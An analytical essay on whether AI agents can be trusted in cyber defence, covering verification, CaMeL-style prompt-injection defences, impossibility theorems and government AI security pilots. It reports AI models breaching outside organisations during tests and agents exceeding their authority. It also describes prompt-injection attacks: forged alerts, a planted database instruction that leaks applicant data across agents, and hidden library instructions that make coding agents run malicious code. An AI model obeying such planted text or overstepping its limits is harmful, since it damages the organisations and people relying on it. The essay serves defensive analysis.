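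Each of these networks has 300 artificial neurons of a type called ReLU, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For any given combination of positive and negative inputs to these neurons, the network reduces to a set of linear equations, which standard software can handle. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, about 10⁹⁰. Modern verifiers therefore first calculate the range of values each neuron can receive over the chosen network inputs. For many neurons this range is entirely positive or entirely negative, and the verifier tries both possibilities only for the rest. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or a time-out.

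Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. In recent rounds of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, they have proved or disproved properties of image classifiers with millions of parameters. The benchmarks have included a network with about 138 million parameters, though only for very small changes to the image. Parameter counts can be a misleading measure of difficulty, which depends largely on how many neurons the verifier has to split. That number grows as the set of inputs gets wider. The language models in leading agents are far larger, and nobody has come close to verifying a broad property of one.

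Even a much faster verifier would need a specification. "Directly ahead" can be written as a range of angles, but nobody knows how to write "a healthy server" as a range of the numbers that a language model receives. A proof about a single pass through the model would also not cover the rest of the agent, which may run the model thousands of times and read new material between runs.

The company could more realistically verify a small classifier that gives each machine a risk score based on 20 measurements. It might prove that more failed logins never lower the score, whatever the other 19 measurements are. The proof would depend on the measurements being accurate, and would no longer apply once the company retrained the classifier.

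A guarantee about a neural network also depends on how computers round numbers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that violated properties a verifier had supposedly proved, because the verifier had not fully allowed for rounding.

### Learners that decline to answer

A classifier can also give a guarantee for some inputs and abstain on the others. Balcan and colleagues describe a learner that considers all the rules in a chosen class that fit all its training data. If those rules all give the same answer for a new case, the learner gives that answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

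Suppose the company classifies alerts by the number of failed logins, and assumes that some threshold separates harmless alerts from malicious ones. In the training data, the highest count for a harmless alert is 40 and the lowest for a malicious one is 60. The true threshold could be anywhere in between, so the learner labels an alert with 30 failures harmless and one with 70 malicious, and abstains at 50. It can also attach a radius to its answer, which is 10 for the alert with 30 failures. If an attacker changed that count by less than 10, the original count was below 40, so the original alert must also have been harmless.

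This guarantee is stronger than the one from smoothing, because the answer is correct as well as stable. It holds as long as the true rule belongs to the chosen class and any tampering stays within the radius. It also holds if different cases become more or less common, though the system may abstain more often. If alerts with 41 to 59 failures went from 2 to 30 per cent of the total, analysts would have fifteen times as many to handle.

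However, the guarantee no longer holds after concept drift. If the company introduces a login system that rarely rejects anyone by mistake, 30 failures may become a strong sign of an intruder, but the learner will still label such alerts as guaranteed harmless.

How often the learner must abstain depends on how much the company is willing to assume. Balcan and colleagues show that the learner can cover a large share of cases when a straight boundary separates harmless alerts from malicious ones and the data follow a well-behaved distribution. But if any rule is possible, then for every alert outside the training data, one rule that fits the data will label it harmless and another will label it malicious, so the learner must always abstain on such alerts. Large neural networks are flexible enough to come close to this case. Balcan and colleagues also prove that no other learner offering the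 same guarantee can cover more cases.

An attacker may also be satisfied if the system abstains. Someone who can add failed logins to thousands of harmless alerts could push them into the uncertain range and keep the analysts busy while the real intrusion goes on elsewhere.

### Protection from the software around the model

All these guarantees concern what a model outputs. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a Google DeepMind system that instead limits what an agent can do when its model has been fooled.

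CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's proposal to use one language model to plan and another to read untrusted material. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL develops this idea. If an analyst asks the agent to summarise the latest alert and send the summary to a colleague, CaMeL works as follows.

1. A privileged model reads the analyst's request, but not the alert. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the alert, has it summarised and sends the result.
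2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the text of the alert in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. To get the summary, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no access to tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. A value calculated from others carries their labels too.
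5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's security policies and allows or refuses the action.

If an intruder hides "disconnect the payroll server" in the alert, only the quarantined model reads it. The summary may be wrong, but the program contains no line that disconnects anything, and the intruder cannot add one.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's actions stay within a plan that depends only on trusted information. The property doesn't require either model to recognise an attack, so it covers every text an attacker could write, which testing could not establish. It does assume that the interpreter works correctly and that the request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. If an intruder persuades the analyst to paste a malicious instruction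 into the request, CaMeL will treat it as the analyst's own.

Agents complete fewer tasks under CaMeL's protection. AgentDojo is a set of simulated jobs, such as handling email and making bank payments, with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its guarantee in place, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without a defence. An earlier version of their paper gave 67 per cent for CaMeL. Some requests are hard to plan for without seeing the data. If the analyst types "do whatever the vendor's email recommends", the privileged model cannot determine which tools the program will need. CaMeL also took significantly longer in the tests for *ToolFence* (2026) than defences that filter text or alter the prompt, because it has to write whole programs.

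### What CaMeL leaves uncovered

Control-flow integrity helps less when the attacker doesn't need to add an action. Suppose the analyst's request is "if the latest alert shows an intruder on a server, disconnect that server". The program then includes a step that disconnects the server, and whether it runs depends on what the quarantined model concludes from the alert. An attacker can write a log entry that makes the healthy payroll server look compromised, and CaMeL will disconnect it while following its plan exactly.

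The company could add a policy that refuses any disconnection based on text from an alert. This would stop the attack, but it would also stop the agent from acting on alerts by itself, which is why the company wanted the agent. CaMeL can therefore protect an agent well from instructions unrelated to its task, but deciding whether an alert is genuine still requires judgment.

A policy that allows disconnection after a person approves it would be a compromise. Nikolaou and colleagues explain that CaMeL checks such a policy only when the program reaches the disconnection. If the plan has no approval step, the agent may do a long analysis before the interpreter refuses the last action. CaMeL's policies also apply to one action at a time, so they cannot naturally express a requirement such as "every incident ticket must be resolved or escalated before the agent finishes".

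Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before it runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of every state the plan could reach, then uses a model checker to search every path through the diagram. If some path disconnects a machine without approval, the privileged model receives that path as feedback and tries to repair the plan. To keep the diagram finite, CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It can prove that the plan requests approval, but not that the person who reviews the request will notice a forged alert.

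CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent used one agent to read a database and another to send messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing some job applicants' details. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

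The first two agents kept to their plans, since their privileged models never received the database text. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated everything in that request as coming from its user. That agent's privileged model therefore received the planted instruction and added an email to its plan. The applicants' details went to the attacker even though all three agents had CaMeL's protection and each followed its own plan.

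Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that any such hierarchy of agents with a source of untrusted data can fail in this way. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent used it separately, and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. Agents completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

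The 0.2 per cent is only an average, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had already found an attack that works against this arrangement. In a different set-up, where the attacker had to change the database agent's own plan, CaMeL stopped the attack in all five trials. Five trials alone would be compatible with an attack success rate of up to about 45 per cent, so CaMeL's design is a better reason than the trials to expect no successes.

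### "Guaranteed safe" AI and its world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a more ambitious kind of guarantee with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

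For the alert-reading agent, the world model would describe which services depend on which servers and what an intruder can do. The specification might be that the agent has less than a one in 10,000 chance per year of mistakenly taking the payroll system offline. This specification refers to events in the network, so it would avoid the difficulty of defining a healthy server by the text an agent reads.

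The proof is only as reliable as the world model, and in security, attackers look for whatever the model leaves out. In Wi-Fi, for example, researchers had proved that the procedure a device and a router use to agree on an encryption key keeps that key secret. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) then showed how to make devices install a key they were already using, which reset their counters and exposed some of the traffic. The attack did not reveal the key, so the proof was still correct, but its mathematical model had not covered when a device installs the key.

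A defender of the proposal could reply that the world model can allow for anything the opponent might do within a broad class, rather than predict what it will do. Cryptographers do this when they assume an attacker can read and alter every message. For example, the company could assume that the agent may send any command, and prove that its network controls reject every disconnection that lacks a valid digital signature from an analyst. The proof requires assumptions only about the controls, the signature scheme and the secrecy of the analysts' keys.

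That reply is convincing, but the property is much weaker than the original claim, since an analyst could still sign an order to disconnect a healthy server. A proof about healthy servers would need a world model that covers how intruders create misleading evidence and how analysts respond to it, which is the kind of behaviour Rushby considers too unpredictable for full assurance.

### Vassilev's theorem

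Some researchers have tried to prove that guarantees against attack are impossible. In the best-known recent attempt, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev of NIST argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. In its announcement the following month, NIST went further and claimed that for any AI system, some prompt will defeat its guardrails.

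The proof in the 2025 preprint concerns a policy that blocks some prompts, and a checker that accepts or rejects proofs of statements about those prompts. The checker never accepts a proof of something false. Vassilev first shows that the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by putting harmless text in front of it. He then considers this statement about a blocked prompt *x*:

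every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A prompt that repeats one word a million times has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a million random characters almost certainly have high complexity.

There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so there must be some that no program of this size outputs. Suppose that, for every *n*, the checker could verify a proof of this fact for at least one blocked prompt. We could then write a search program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, in order of length, and outputs the first prompt for which it finds a valid proof.

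The search program consists of a fixed part and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and *n* is one million, the program is about 10,020 bits long. It would find a proof that no program shorter than a million bits can output a certain prompt, and then output that prompt itself. This is a contradiction, so for large *n* the checker can never verify such a proof, even though the statement to be proved is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

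This argument is valid, and is essentially Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem applied to blocked prompts. Vassilev concludes that for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it and get the AI system to produce harmful information.

The checker's inability to prove that a prompt has high complexity does not mean it cannot identify the prompt as harmful. A filter can block a message without determining the length of the shortest program that prints it. The policy also already blocks every prompt used in the proof.

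Earlier in the paper, Vassilev gives a more relevant example of a statement to check, namely that the policy deems prompt *x* unacceptable. But the proof does not use that statement and would not work if it did, because when the policy is a program that always finishes, anyone can prove that it blocks *x* by running it on *x* and recording the steps.

A filter that blocks every prompt shows the gap. The theorem applies because the filter blocks infinitely many prompts, and there are prompts whose high complexity no checker can prove. Yet no harmful prompt gets past the filter. This filter is useless, but the theorem also applies to a filter that accepts ten fixed commands and rejects all other text. If the ten commands are safe, no prompt can do harm, and some security tools could reasonably work this way.

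Vassilev offers a second theorem for real systems, which accept prompts of limited length. In one of the two cases its proof considers, short programs can output all the blocked prompts, so the statement about complexity is false for every one of them. Vassilev counts this as satisfying the theorem because no checker can prove the statement. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot prove, so a false statement does not satisfy it.

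In the other case, at least one blocked prompt has no short program, and the proof lets *n* grow until the search program is much shorter than *n*. But a program can always output a prompt by containing a copy of it, so in a finite space the claim that a prompt has no short program becomes false for every prompt once *n* is large enough. If prompts can be very long, the argument may still work for some range of *n*, but it would again be about complexity.

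The conclusion about guardrails is wrong when the prompt space is small enough. If an agent accepts only a 16-bit status code, the company can test its response to all 65,536 possible inputs. A language model that accepts a million tokens (the units of text it reads), with 100,000 options for each token, has 10 to the power of 5 million possible prompts. Vassilev is right that nobody could test them all, but that is because there are too many, which has nothing to do with Gödel.

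Vassilev's argument about language is stronger. An attacker can hide a request in a poem, a piece of fiction or a picture made of punctuation marks, or build up to it over several messages. He argues that a finite set of rules cannot anticipate all these disguises. His argument resembles Hart's point about vehicles in the park, and the adaptive attacks on published defences support it. It is a good reason to doubt filters that try to separate harmful from harmless language, but it is empirical and does not apply to the filter with ten commands.

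There seems to be no published rebuttal of the paper. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) builds on it and claims that no fixed verifier can certify all sufficiently complex cases in which an AI system complies with its policy. The theorem shows that a verifier cannot prove the combined statement "this case complies and has complexity above *n*" when *n* is large. But the difficulty again comes from the part about complexity, which a verifier can leave out. If the policy is "send no disconnection command", anyone can confirm compliance by reading the output, even if the input was a million random characters.

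Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output, which is sensible where somebody can write the specification. However, a program that checks those proofs is also a fixed verifier, so the claimed limit would apply to it too.

### An impossibility result about agents

A different theorem, in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026), directly concerns dangerous behaviour. It applies to an agent that can write and run programs, with a guardrail that inspects each program before it runs. A program counts as dangerous if it behaves in the same way as some known dangerous program. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way, so no guardrail can block every dangerous program while allowing all others.

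The theorem rules out perfect guardrails, so the company must accept either missing some dangerous programs or blocking some safe ones. A guardrail that blocks everything catches every dangerous program, and so does one that allows only a few programs already proved safe. Programmers accept a similar tradeoff when they use a language whose compiler rejects any program it cannot show to be free of certain faults, including some that would have run correctly.

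Franco and Gershenson also show that a finite list of forbidden programs always misses some dangerous ones, because anyone can make endless variants of a program by adding code that never runs. A list of permitted tools may also fail if it includes an interpreter, which runs whatever program it receives as data, because the agent can then run a forbidden program using only approved tools. A company can therefore make much stronger claims about an agent that has ten fixed commands than about one with access to a command line.

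Another of their proofs shows that no method can correctly predict whether every agent is safe. For any given method, the proof constructs an agent that runs the method on its own code, then does something dangerous if the method predicts it is safe and behaves harmlessly if the method predicts danger. But the company only has to judge the agents it might install, and it can turn down any that its method cannot handle.

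These results assume that programs can run for an unlimited time. Franco and Gershenson accept that with limits on time, memory and program size, a procedure can in principle decide whether an agent is safe, because the agent must eventually stop or return to an earlier state. They show that the problem is still PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems. This result applies to the hardest cases, which may not include an agent designed to be easy to check.

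### NIST's practical advice

NIST concludes from Vassilev's paper that organisations should stop treating AI security as something they can finish before release. It recommends that they employ red teams to look for new adversarial prompts, continually update their guardrails against those prompts, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks require more resources than attackers have.

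This is good advice even without the theorem. Adaptive attackers have broken most of the published defences they tried, ordinary drift makes old tests less relevant, and suppliers replace models. Any one of these would justify continuous monitoring and updating. Even if the theorem did show that some harmful prompt always gets through, it would add little, because it does not establish how long an attacker would need to find one, and the economic part of the advice depends entirely on that time.

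Taking the theorem at face value may also discourage people from looking for guarantees that are available. Vassilev says in NIST's announcement that nobody can claim to be robust against all adversarial prompts. He is probably right that nobody can guarantee a language model will never produce harmful text. But no prompt to the agent can get around network controls that require an analyst's signature, as long as the controls work and the keys stay secret. If a red team finds a new way to mislead the model, the company has a reason to update the model but not those controls.

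## Why assurance deficits matter in security work

A writing assistant can be useful even if nobody can vouch for its accuracy, because readers notice many of its mistakes and can easily correct them. An assurance deficit in the alert-reading agent is more serious because the agent has more power over the company's systems, some of its mistakes leave no trace, and attackers benefit from finding its weaknesses.

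### Why failures cost more

Security tools need high privileges. A tool that looks for malicious software has to read other programs' files and memory, and one that stops intruders must be able to disable accounts and shut down machines. An intruder who takes over such a tool gains all of its access. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that a single failure in an agent with too many privileges can quickly become a serious incident.

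Failures can also go unnoticed, as when the agent dismisses a genuine intrusion. Claude models broke into outside organisations during tests as early as April 2026. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, report that Anthropic discovered this only in July, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to audit its tests. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC's warning service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises in the year to August 2026. Presumably many of them had noticed nothing.

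Intruders also deliberately search security tools for faults, whereas a company may never find out that its payroll program mishandles surnames of more than 60 letters.

Finally, a wrong defensive action does damage of its own. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, discusses this in *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, September 2026). An attack that goes wrong usually just fails, whereas defenders work on the live systems they are trying to protect. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, gives two of Chismon's examples: a patch that takes down the connection staff use for remote work, and a firewall rule that breaks a business function. Chismon adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a botched defence that does the same.

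### Why attackers can use less reliable AI

In tests by AISI, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 runs. If each run independently has a 60 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tries three times has a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries five times has a 99 per cent chance. A defender with the same success rate who faces ten separate intrusions would stop all ten about 0.6 per cent of the time.

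Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the rate, which could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent, but the attacker's advantage remains across that range. Even at 26 per cent, the attacker would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. At 88 per cent, the defender would stop all ten intrusions only about 28 per cent of the time. However, the simulated network had no defenders to notice failed attempts, so retrying would be riskier on a real network.

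METR's time horizon shows how much performance falls when a task demands more reliability. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a given probability. For Mythos Preview, it is at least 16 hours at 50 per cent success but only about 3 hours at 80 per cent.

A defender may need 99 per cent reliability, which can be roughly extrapolated from the two published figures. METR fits a curve on which each halving of task length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Going from 16 hours to 3 takes about 2.4 halvings and raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, so each halving multiplies them by about 1.8. Reaching 99:1 would take about eight halvings, which shortens the task from 16 hours to about four minutes. The exact number is unreliable because the data provide little information about that end of the curve and METR's tasks are mostly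 not defensive ones. Still, the estimate shows that a model able to do two days' work half the time may be dependable only on very short tasks.

Retrying also helps only someone who can tell which attempt worked. As Martin reports, Chismon argues that attackers get a clear signal, because the exploit works or the malware contacts its operators, while defensive work often has no clear state that counts as success. If the company runs its agent ten times on the same alert and gets "intruder" six times and "backup" four times, it still doesn't know which answer is right.

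The asymmetry can favour defenders when an attack has many steps. If an intrusion takes ten steps and defenders have an independent 20 per cent chance of detecting each one, they will detect 89 per cent of intrusions before the last step is complete. Security teams therefore monitor many kinds of activity and accept weak signals.

### One genuine alarm in a hundred

Suppose the company's monitoring software examines a million events, of which 10 are malicious. It detects 99 per cent of malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Despite these low error rates, the software will raise about 10 true alarms (0.99 × 10) and 1,000 false ones (0.001 × 999,990), so only about 1 alarm in 100 will be genuine.

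If the agent disconnected a machine after every alarm, it would cut off about 1,000 healthy machines to stop 10 intrusions. On a 5,000-machine network that produces a million events a day, it could disconnect up to a fifth of the machines every day, which is more disruption than most intruders could cause without being noticed.

Better detection would hardly help, because even a perfect detection rate would add only a tenth of a true alarm on average. The company would have to reduce the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to one in 100,000, for half of its alarms to be genuine. By the rule of three, it would need about 300,000 harmless events without a false alarm to support that rate. It could probably collect that many events, but a software update that made 0.1 per cent of harmless events look suspicious would bring back all 1,000 false alarms.

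Whether automatic disconnection is still worthwhile depends on how much a mistaken disconnection costs. If stopping an intrusion saves £100,000 on average, acting on the true alarms saves about £990,000, so the company gains as long as each mistaken disconnection costs less than about £990. That may well be true of a laptop whose owner can wait an hour, but not of the payroll server. An intruder who knows about the policy can also trigger false alarms on purpose.

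An agent that investigates each alarm could greatly increase the share of alarms that are genuine. If it keeps 99 per cent of the true alarms and dismisses 99 per cent of the false ones, about 10 of each would remain, so half would be genuine. This works only if the agent uses evidence the first detector did not, such as the backup schedule. It also assumes that intruders cannot write something that persuades the agent to dismiss the alarms they trigger.

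### Agents that ran the code they were checking

In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, showed that an attacker could use a defensive task to attack the defender. They asked coding agents to check an open-source library for security problems, as a company might do before using it. Instructions hidden in the library led the agents to run a malicious program on the machine they were using for the review.

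The demonstration worked on Anthropic's Claude Code with the models Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. According to ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*, both products were in modes that let them approve their own commands, and neither warned the user. Roey Eliyahu, who runs the security company Salt Security, told ITPro that the same attack worked unchanged on all four models. He sees this as a structural weakness rather than a bug that developers can patch.

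A demonstration like this can disprove some claims without establishing how often such attacks succeed. For example, if a company wants assurance that no text in a library can make its agent run an attacker's program, one success shows that the claim is false for that set-up.

AI Now draws a much broader conclusion, that agentic AI is unfit for safety-critical and national security uses, including cyber defence. It argues that language models cannot distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions, and that changing the models won't fix this because the limitation is inherent in their architecture. It advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, or if its output informs security-critical decisions.

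The first part of this argument is strong, given how badly published defences did against adaptive attacks. But a company can also restrict what happens after the model is fooled. Running the review on a disposable machine with no network access or stored passwords would leave the attacker's program with little to steal or damage. CaMeL goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. AI Now acknowledges that companies may limit an agent's autonomy, but expects them to struggle to resolve the problem fully.

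Isolating the agent would still not make its verdict reliable. The attacker may only need the agent to report that the library is safe, because the company will then install it on its real systems. AI Now's objection to using an agent's output in critical decisions applies here even if the agent cannot run anything.

AI Now also considers human approval insufficient, because people under time pressure may trust the machine too much or grow tired of its requests. The base-rate example makes this plausible, since an analyst asked to approve 1,010 disconnections would have to reject about 99 per cent of them. An approval step could still work well for a few important servers, where requests are rare enough for somebody to examine each one. Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI told ITPro that the findings should not rule out using AI in defensive security work.

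### The case for using AI anyway

People who favour AI in defence can accept that agents lack strong assurance and still argue that waiting to use them would be worse. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports the NCSC as saying that attackers can already use AI to cut reconnaissance and vulnerability searches from weeks to minutes. Gallagher and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents accidentally breached Hugging Face in only hours.

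At that speed, human review may not be practical. If an analyst spends five minutes on each alarm in the base-rate example, 1,010 alarms will take 84 hours. A company with one analyst on duty at night will leave most of them unread until an intruder has finished. The agent might mistakenly dismiss 1 per cent of the true alarms, but that would be much better than never getting to most of them.

Automated attacks are also becoming common. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes programs that use groups of agents to probe networks for weaknesses. Their developers intended them for authorised testing, but criminals soon adopted them. The security firm Infrawatch found 10,848 services running such programs on 8,105 hosts, though some presumably belong to legitimate testers.

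But stopping an attack at machine speed does not always require AI. The NCSC says these programs mostly exploit basic weaknesses, such as default or leaked passwords. Its advice includes limiting how many requests an account can make and planting false credentials that raise an alarm when anyone uses them. Both measures work automatically without a language model, and the company can test them much more thoroughly than it could test one. The NCSC expects AI to become the best defence in time, but says programmes to build it need to mature first.

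The second argument for AI is that the existing alternatives also lack strong assurance. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Falcon software, which runs deep inside Windows to detect intruders. The update crashed computers around the world, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand.

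In its analysis of what went wrong with that update, CrowdStrike explained that part of the software expected 21 input values but received only 20, and that the program for checking updates had missed the mismatch. Conventional software with high privileges had caused the kind of damage people fear from an AI agent, though no agent had decided to send the update. Human analysts have no certified failure rate either. They get tired, misread logs and fall for forged messages.

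Strictly applying the norm that authority should rest on supported claims would disqualify many tools and people that companies already rely on. Someone has to decide what to do about an alert, even if the decision is to do nothing. A fair comparison would therefore test the agent, the analysts and the existing tools on the same alerts under the same attacks, and measure the harm each prevents and causes.

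This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfection only from AI, but AI is harder to assure than the alternatives. Once CrowdStrike's engineers had found the missing value, they could add a check to prevent the same fault, but after an agent misreads a log entry, its developers may be unable to say which other entries would mislead it. A single text may also mislead the same agent at 1,000 companies within an hour, whereas human analysts at those companies will make different mistakes. CrowdStrike's customers shared a failure too, and the outage shows how much damage that can do.

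The NCSC's planned Cyber Shield would use "red" agents to find weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, and "blue" agents to detect and contain attacks. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the government has announced £60 million for the first phase. Futurescot lists six capabilities the plan requires, some of which need further research. They include cooperation between agents controlled by different organisations, information-sharing across those organisations, and automatic blocking of malicious websites on a national scale.

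Another requirement is reliable, explainable AI that system owners can trust to make safe changes in real time. That is close to the assurance these agents currently lack, so the plan does not imply that the NCSC considers the problem solved. Chismon says that agentic defence is not ready for anyone to rely on, and that organisations should keep improving their security in traditional ways. The NCSC thinks defenders will need these agents but should not give them critical authority yet.

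### What AI has already found and fixed

The best evidence that AI helps cyber defence comes from finding and repairing software flaws. At a series of UK government events, staff used leading models to search public code from nine departments. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reports 407 findings, including flaws that could let an outsider bypass a login or run programs. Staff have fixed all the critical and high-risk flaws they judged exploitable. The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding, excluding the time people spent checking the results.

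Two later reports describe a larger effort. *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie* (Moise, 2026) reports, citing parliamentary documents, that two pilots found and helped fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws* calls the pilot programme Project Dromos and reports a government statement that all the critical weaknesses it identified have been fixed. The government found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

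These counts do not include the flaws the models missed, and a large count may partly reflect how much old code nobody had examined closely. They also come from the government that ran the pilots. Still, an intruder might have found any of the confirmed flaws first.

The AI Cyber Challenge provides a more controlled test, because its organisers planted many of the flaws themselves in widely used open-source programs. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran this contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. According to the results DARPA announced in August 2025, the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied repairs for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task.

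These results were unusually convincing because the scoring did not require the organisers to trust any system's reports of its own work. A system could prove that it had found a flaw by submitting an input that triggered it. A repair had to stop the flaw from being triggered while the program still passed its ordinary tests.

### Outputs that can be checked

Much of the disagreement about AI in security arises because it is easier to confirm that a program has a flaw than to confirm that it has none. If an AI agent reports that a certain input crashes a program, a company can run the program with that input on a separate machine. If the program crashes, the report is true, however unreliable the agent is. But no single test can confirm a report that the program has no flaws, because that claim covers every possible input.

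An independent check also lets defenders retry, as attackers can. An agent whose reports of flaws are right only 10 per cent of the time can still be useful, because the company can test 100 reports, keep the 10 that it confirms and discard the rest. This works only if checking takes little time and effort. At the UK events, agents produced possible flaws faster than people could validate them, so teams had to filter the results before anyone reviewed them.

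Most security tasks allow some checking but leave part of the claim uncertain:

| Output | What the company can check | What may remain wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A reported flaw | Whether a given input triggers it | How much harm it could do in practice |
| A repair | Whether the old attack fails and the tests pass | Other routes to the same flaw, and functions the tests miss |
| A summary of threat reports | Whether each statement appears in a source | Important facts the summary leaves out |
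| A disconnection | Whether the machine is offline | Whether disconnecting it was justified |
| An all-clear | Usually only samples of the evidence behind it | An intrusion or flaw that nobody noticed |

A repair is harder to check than a reported flaw but easier to check than an all-clear. For example, the agent could stop a crash by making the program reject all files longer than a page. The attack would fail and a short set of tests might pass, but customers with longer files could no longer use the service. The company would discover the mistake if its tests included a long file, or if a programmer read the change before it went live.

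Checking an agent's output also doesn't show what the agent did to produce it. In AI Now's demonstration, a program ran during the review, before the agent delivered a verdict. In the capture-the-flag incidents of 2026, organisers could easily check whether an agent had found the hidden information, but that check would not have revealed an attack on an outside company. The company using the agent therefore has to contain it while it works, even when the results can be checked perfectly.

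Much of the dispute disappears when both conditions are in place. AI Now's evidence gives little reason to reject a flaw-finding agent that runs in isolation if someone independently reproduces its findings. The government pilots provide little support for trusting an agent's statement that a library is safe. The AI Security Institute's post *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, lists three defensive uses of AI: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. Hardening often produces results the company can check before it acts, but automated response often requires action before anyone can find out whether the agent was right.

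Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for human analysts, but AI Now's rule would exclude such summaries if they drew on untrusted material and informed a critical decision. Chismon's advice seems more reasonable when analysts also read the original reports or have other sources, because a bad summary then mainly wastes time. If they read only the summary, a missing warning can do as much harm as a mistaken all-clear.

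The other concerns automatic response, where the choice depends on the action. The NCSC's framework considers an action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Disconnecting one laptop for ten minutes scores well on most of these. Changing a firewall rule for the whole company may not, because its effects can spread to systems nobody thought of.

Chismon also wants research into how to prove that a supposedly low-risk action really is low risk. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* gives two examples. AI might analyse traffic logs to show that an organisation knows every route its clients use to connect, or examine a program to establish every network connection it could make. Either result could show, before the agent blocks a route, whether doing so would break anything.

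Analyzing a program could provide much stronger assurance than reviewing its traffic logs. Six months of logs may show no traffic on a route that a company uses once a year to submit its accounts. An analysis of the program could reveal that connection even if it had never been used. If the analysis also produced a proof that a small, conventional program could check, the company would not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

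## What would have to be shown before AI is trusted in security work

Automatic response leaves little time for checking, so the company has to gather its evidence beforehand and limit the damage in case that evidence is wrong. Eight requirements would help, each by reducing a different assurance deficit.

1. The company states a claim limited by task, operating conditions, opponent and duration. Without these limits, nobody can tell what evidence would be enough.
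2. Testers attack the agent adaptively and report how much effort they made. Otherwise, a clean result may only mean that they stopped early.
3. The company can detect when the agent has left its operating conditions. Otherwise, it may rely on test results that no longer apply.
4. The agent has so little authority that the company could tolerate the worst it can do. Less then depends on the model's judgment, which is the hardest part to assure.
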